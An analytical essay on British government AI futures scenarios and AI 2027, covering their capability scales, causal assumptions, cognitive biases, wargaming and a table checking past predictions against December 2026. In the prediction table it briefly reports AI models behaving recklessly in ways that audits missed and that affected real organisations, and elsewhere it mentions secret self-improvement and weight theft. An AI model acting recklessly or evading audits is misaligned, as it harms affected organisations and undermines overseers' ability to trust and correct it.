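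The Government Office for Science acknowledges in its 2026 edition that progress is "jagged" and expects AI to approach human level in some strategically important fields before others, but its capability scale cannot show this unevenness. The 2023 scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce featured fairly narrow systems and scored 4 for capability, while AI "Wild West", with a wide range of moderately capable systems, scored 3. A reader cannot tell from either score whether the AI could attack a power grid.

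Misuse depends on a system's strongest dangerous ability, but replacing an office worker depends on the weakest ability that the job requires. Suppose a system scores 5 for hacking and 2 for each of four other abilities. Its average of 2.6 understates how useful it is to a criminal who wants to break into a bank, and overstates how useful it is to an employer who needs all five abilities.

Even software with hardly any general ability can be dangerous. In 2023, the Government Office for Science described how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals found that its MegaSyn software could generate 40,000 potentially toxic substances overnight. In 2026, developers and the US government restricted models mainly because of what they could do in cybersecurity, so those restrictions support a link between access and hacking ability better than one between access and general capability.

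### Causes that run both ways

Annex B explains how capability might affect access, security and cooperation, but all three can also affect capability. Wide access can speed up progress because customers' payments help fund the next training run and competitors learn from the answers that commercial models give. Developers who stop to fix a safety problem slow down. Export controls can hold back a country that needs foreign chips, and a treaty that limits training would hold back everyone.

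The direction of cause and effect matters for policy. Suppose an analyst finds that states cooperate most when AI is least capable. If capable AI drives states apart, slowing AI development might improve relations. But if states cooperate first and then agree to limit AI, a country that slows down alone may get no improvement.

Capability can also affect cooperation in two opposite ways. It could start an arms race, but the experts consulted in 2023 also thought that the controlled access they expected with very capable AI would make cooperation easier. In a simple model with straight-line effects,

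total effect = direct effect + (effect of capability on access × effect of access on cooperation)

As an invented example, if the direct effect of capability on cooperation is −0.5, the effect of capability on access is −0.6 and the effect of access on cooperation is −0.4, then the indirect effect through access is −0.6 × −0.4 = 0.24 and the total effect is −0.5 + 0.24 = −0.26. If the direct effect were only −0.2, the total would be 0.04, and more capable AI would go with slightly more cooperation.

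### Shared causes

Capability and concentration can rise together even if neither affects the other. A company with far more computing power than its rivals can train a better model, and the same advantage makes it hard for them to catch up. If the leaders' computing power had a correlation of 0.8 with capability and 0.7 with concentration, and nothing else connected the two, the correlation between capability and concentration would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. In that case, better algorithms that raised capability without extra chips would leave concentration unchanged.

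A shortage of computing power is harder to interpret because it can first concentrate AI and then spread it. In the 2023 scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, a conflict disrupts chip supplies in 2025, and only the big laboratories can afford the remaining chips. But the shortage also leads open-source developers to look for methods that need fewer chips, which later puts them at the frontier. The access score for 2030 reflects only the end result.

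Rivalry between states is another possible shared cause. A government that fears losing may pay for larger training runs, keep the results secret and rush safety tests. Capability would then rise while access, security and cooperation fell, as in Take-Off. In that case, making AI less capable would not remove the rivalry that caused all four changes.

### Leaving out the government

Leaving out new British policies makes the scenarios useful for testing plans but less realistic. In 2023 the Government Office for Science itself called it implausible that the UK government would do nothing before 2030. Laws, safety tests and treaties are among the main ways to stop capable AI from becoming dangerous or divisive, so leaving them out makes the link between capability and those outcomes look stronger.

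The scenarios do include what other governments do, and some of it makes matters worse. A reader sees the American restrictions on access in Take-Off, for example, without any British attempt to negotiate wider access or better safeguards. (Britain could not end an American arms race with China alone, so for that part of the story the omission matters less.)

The rule also has an exception in Augmented Growth, where the EU and the Five Eyes countries establish shared safety standards. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so the most cooperative scenario in the set requires the British government to act.

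### Why detailed stories feel likely

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how detail affects judgements of probability. In 1982 they asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely, since it is only one of the ways the first could happen. But the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

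Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the whole story more believable. Scenario writers add such reasons on purpose, because a department can't plan for events that have no apparent cause.

A reader of Annex B can easily make the same mistake and assume that, because every part of Take-Off seems likely, the whole story is likely too. Suppose that, if AI becomes very capable, narrow access, poor security and hostility between states each have a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.7³, or about 34%. It could be as high as 70% if one cause produces them all, or as low as 10% if they tend to exclude one another.

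People also tend to consider an event more likely after imagining it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll found that imagining a particular candidate winning made people more inclined to expect that result. The effect may be stronger for stories about danger, because participants in a small public consultation on the 2023 British scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities.

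*Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) argues that stories bring the future to life by placing the audience in it, but that their authors can't control how others use them. For example, many readers could reasonably take the title of AI 2027 as a forecast. But when the scenario came out, three of its authors had median estimates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

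### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that capability should be at the centre of these scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. They argue that a better model gives its owner little extra power until people have found uses for it, learned to trust it and reorganised their work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and production lines, which took decades.

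Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with AI 2027 to different views of where progress happens. In AI 2027, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect researchers to need repeated feedback from people who use AI in the real world.

If they are right, the link between capability and access could reverse, because a company that kept its best model in-house would lose the feedback needed to improve it. States would also have less reason to panic about a rival's new model, since the rival's army and industries would need years to make use of it. That delay could also give safety researchers and legislators more time to work. The Government Office for Science accepts part of this argument. Its 2026 scenarios generally assume that people will adopt AI more widely as it improves, but it warns that legal, cultural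 and organisational barriers could prevent that.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that current arguments about its limits no longer apply. An AI system that learns as well as the best humans could take over a new task without waiting for someone to redesign the job around it.

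Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the laboratory. But they admit that self-improving AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. Some results from 2026 favour the AI Futures Project. In one, AI agents found better safety training methods in hours without any outside users. Other results favour Narayanan and Kapoor, such as the finding that OpenAI's staff gave AI much shorter tasks than METR's measure implied.

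For the next few years, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In July 2025 members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and failed to find any. They later published 11 points of agreement through Asterisk, including these:

- AI will be a normal technology until it can do virtually everything as well as top humans. If developers build and deploy such AI within a decade, it will not be normal.
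- AI may soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks but still sometimes fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, in 2029.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Independent auditors should evaluate frontier models, and rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

One expectation the two sides shared is already out of date. They thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by December 2026 OpenAI's models had done original security research without human help.

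The two sides still disagree about the long term. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Governments can require audits and train their own experts before that question is settled, since both sides support these measures.

### Games with human players

In a written scenario, the authors decide how every government and company reacts. The game Intelligence Rising leaves those decisions to players, who take the parts of governments and technology companies as AI becomes more capable. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from facilitators who oversaw 43 sessions of the game over four years.

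Races between the players repeatedly destabilized the situation, and international cooperation was crucial for reducing the risk of catastrophe. Companies and governments had trouble agreeing on what they wanted, and AI could transform the situation quickly. The conflict between companies and their governments usefully extends the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, which treats each team as a single player with one set of goals.

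Games are useful for finding possibilities that a writer might overlook. If something happens in 7% of games, 43 independent games have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once. But that 7% is weak evidence of how often real states would do the same thing.

Townend and colleagues praise games as "consequence-free settings" where people can take risks and try out ideas, but players who lose nothing by starting a war are poor stand-ins for national leaders. A president has to consider voters, generals and the possibility of millions of deaths, and can consult specialists for weeks. The results also depend on the rules the designers choose. If those rules make a small lead in AI extremely valuable, players have a good reason to race, and repeating the game 43 times does not test whether the rules are realistic.

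A better experiment would change one rule at a time. For example, facilitators could give half the groups a reliable way to inspect their rivals' data centres, to test whether inspections make players race less. The result would still not predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

Governments already use related exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted. Officials know more than most players about how governments work, but a workshop still can't give them real stakes. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveys methods from fiction to group exercises and concludes that none can reliably predict the future of AI. Avin recommends a balanced mix to reduce surprises.

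### Earlier expectations and the position in December 2026

Some predictions are now old enough to check. The 2023 British edition listed developments that its experts expected in most futures and the extremes they considered plausible for 2030. AI 2027 gave dates for specific events, though its authors did not expect every detail to come true.

| Source and subject | Expectation | Position in December 2026 | Result |
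|---|---|---|---|
| UK, capability | Frontier models keep improving for the next few years | The best models finish software tasks that take people about a week | Held |
| UK, capability | At the low extreme for 2030, AI only responds to requests under human oversight | AI agents already do long tasks with little supervision | Failed |
| UK, access | A few big companies stay at or near the frontier | A few companies lead, with the best open model about three months behind | Held |
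| UK, safety | More general models are harder to evaluate | Anthropic's audits missed reckless behaviour that later affected real organisations | Held |
| UK, cooperation | All five scenarios score 3 or less for 2030 | The US and China are talking but have no shared standards | Too early |
| AI 2027, capability | AI makes research on methods at least 1.5 times as fast in 2026 | METR's time horizons measure task length, not the speed of research | Unclear |
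| AI 2027, access | The public can use the leading company's best model from early 2026 | Anthropic restricted its best model in April, but OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 Astra widely in November | Partly held |
| AI 2027, access | China is about six months behind in mid-2026 | The best open models, which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind in hacking in July | Held |
| AI 2027, weight security | The leading company reaches SL3 by February 2027 | Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Nearly held |
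| AI 2027, cooperation | China starts merging its AI research into one collective in mid-2026 | The Chinese company Moonshot AI still published its best model's weights in November | No public sign |
| AI 2027, cooperation | The US and China reach no agreement until AI systems negotiate one | They have announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Partly failed |

Most of the expectations that proved correct followed trends that were already visible when the scenarios were written. Someone who only extended those trends would have done about as well, so these successes are weak evidence for the scenario method. The misses mostly involved decisions, such as Anthropic restricting a model and the United States and China agreeing to start talks.

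The failure at the low end of the British capability scale is more serious. The 2023 edition set the low end as a plausible extreme for 2030, but AI had passed it by 2026. A department that tested its plans only against that scenario would have prepared for AI that is now behind the frontier. The 2026 edition raised the bottom of the scale, but the new limits still depend on what experts can imagine.

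The British scenarios also included turning points for 2025. In one, a conflict cut off the supply of advanced chips. In another, a worldwide shortage of data centres made developers concentrate on narrow systems. OpenAI instead went on to train a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, in its largest training run. This makes those two routes to 2030 less relevant, though other events could still lead to similar futures.

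How realistic a scenario's timeline looks can depend on when it is checked. AI 2027 looked too fast later in 2025, when its three authors had moved their median estimates for human-level AI back to 2030, 2033 and 2035. The project's November 2026 forecast for AI researchers concerns an earlier milestone than matching top humans at virtually everything, so the dates are not directly comparable. But with that milestone expected in 2027, the scenario's pace looked less extreme.

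The most important claims remain untested, because AI 2027 sets the theft and the vote on Agent-4 at dates that have not yet arrived, and the British scenarios describe 2030.
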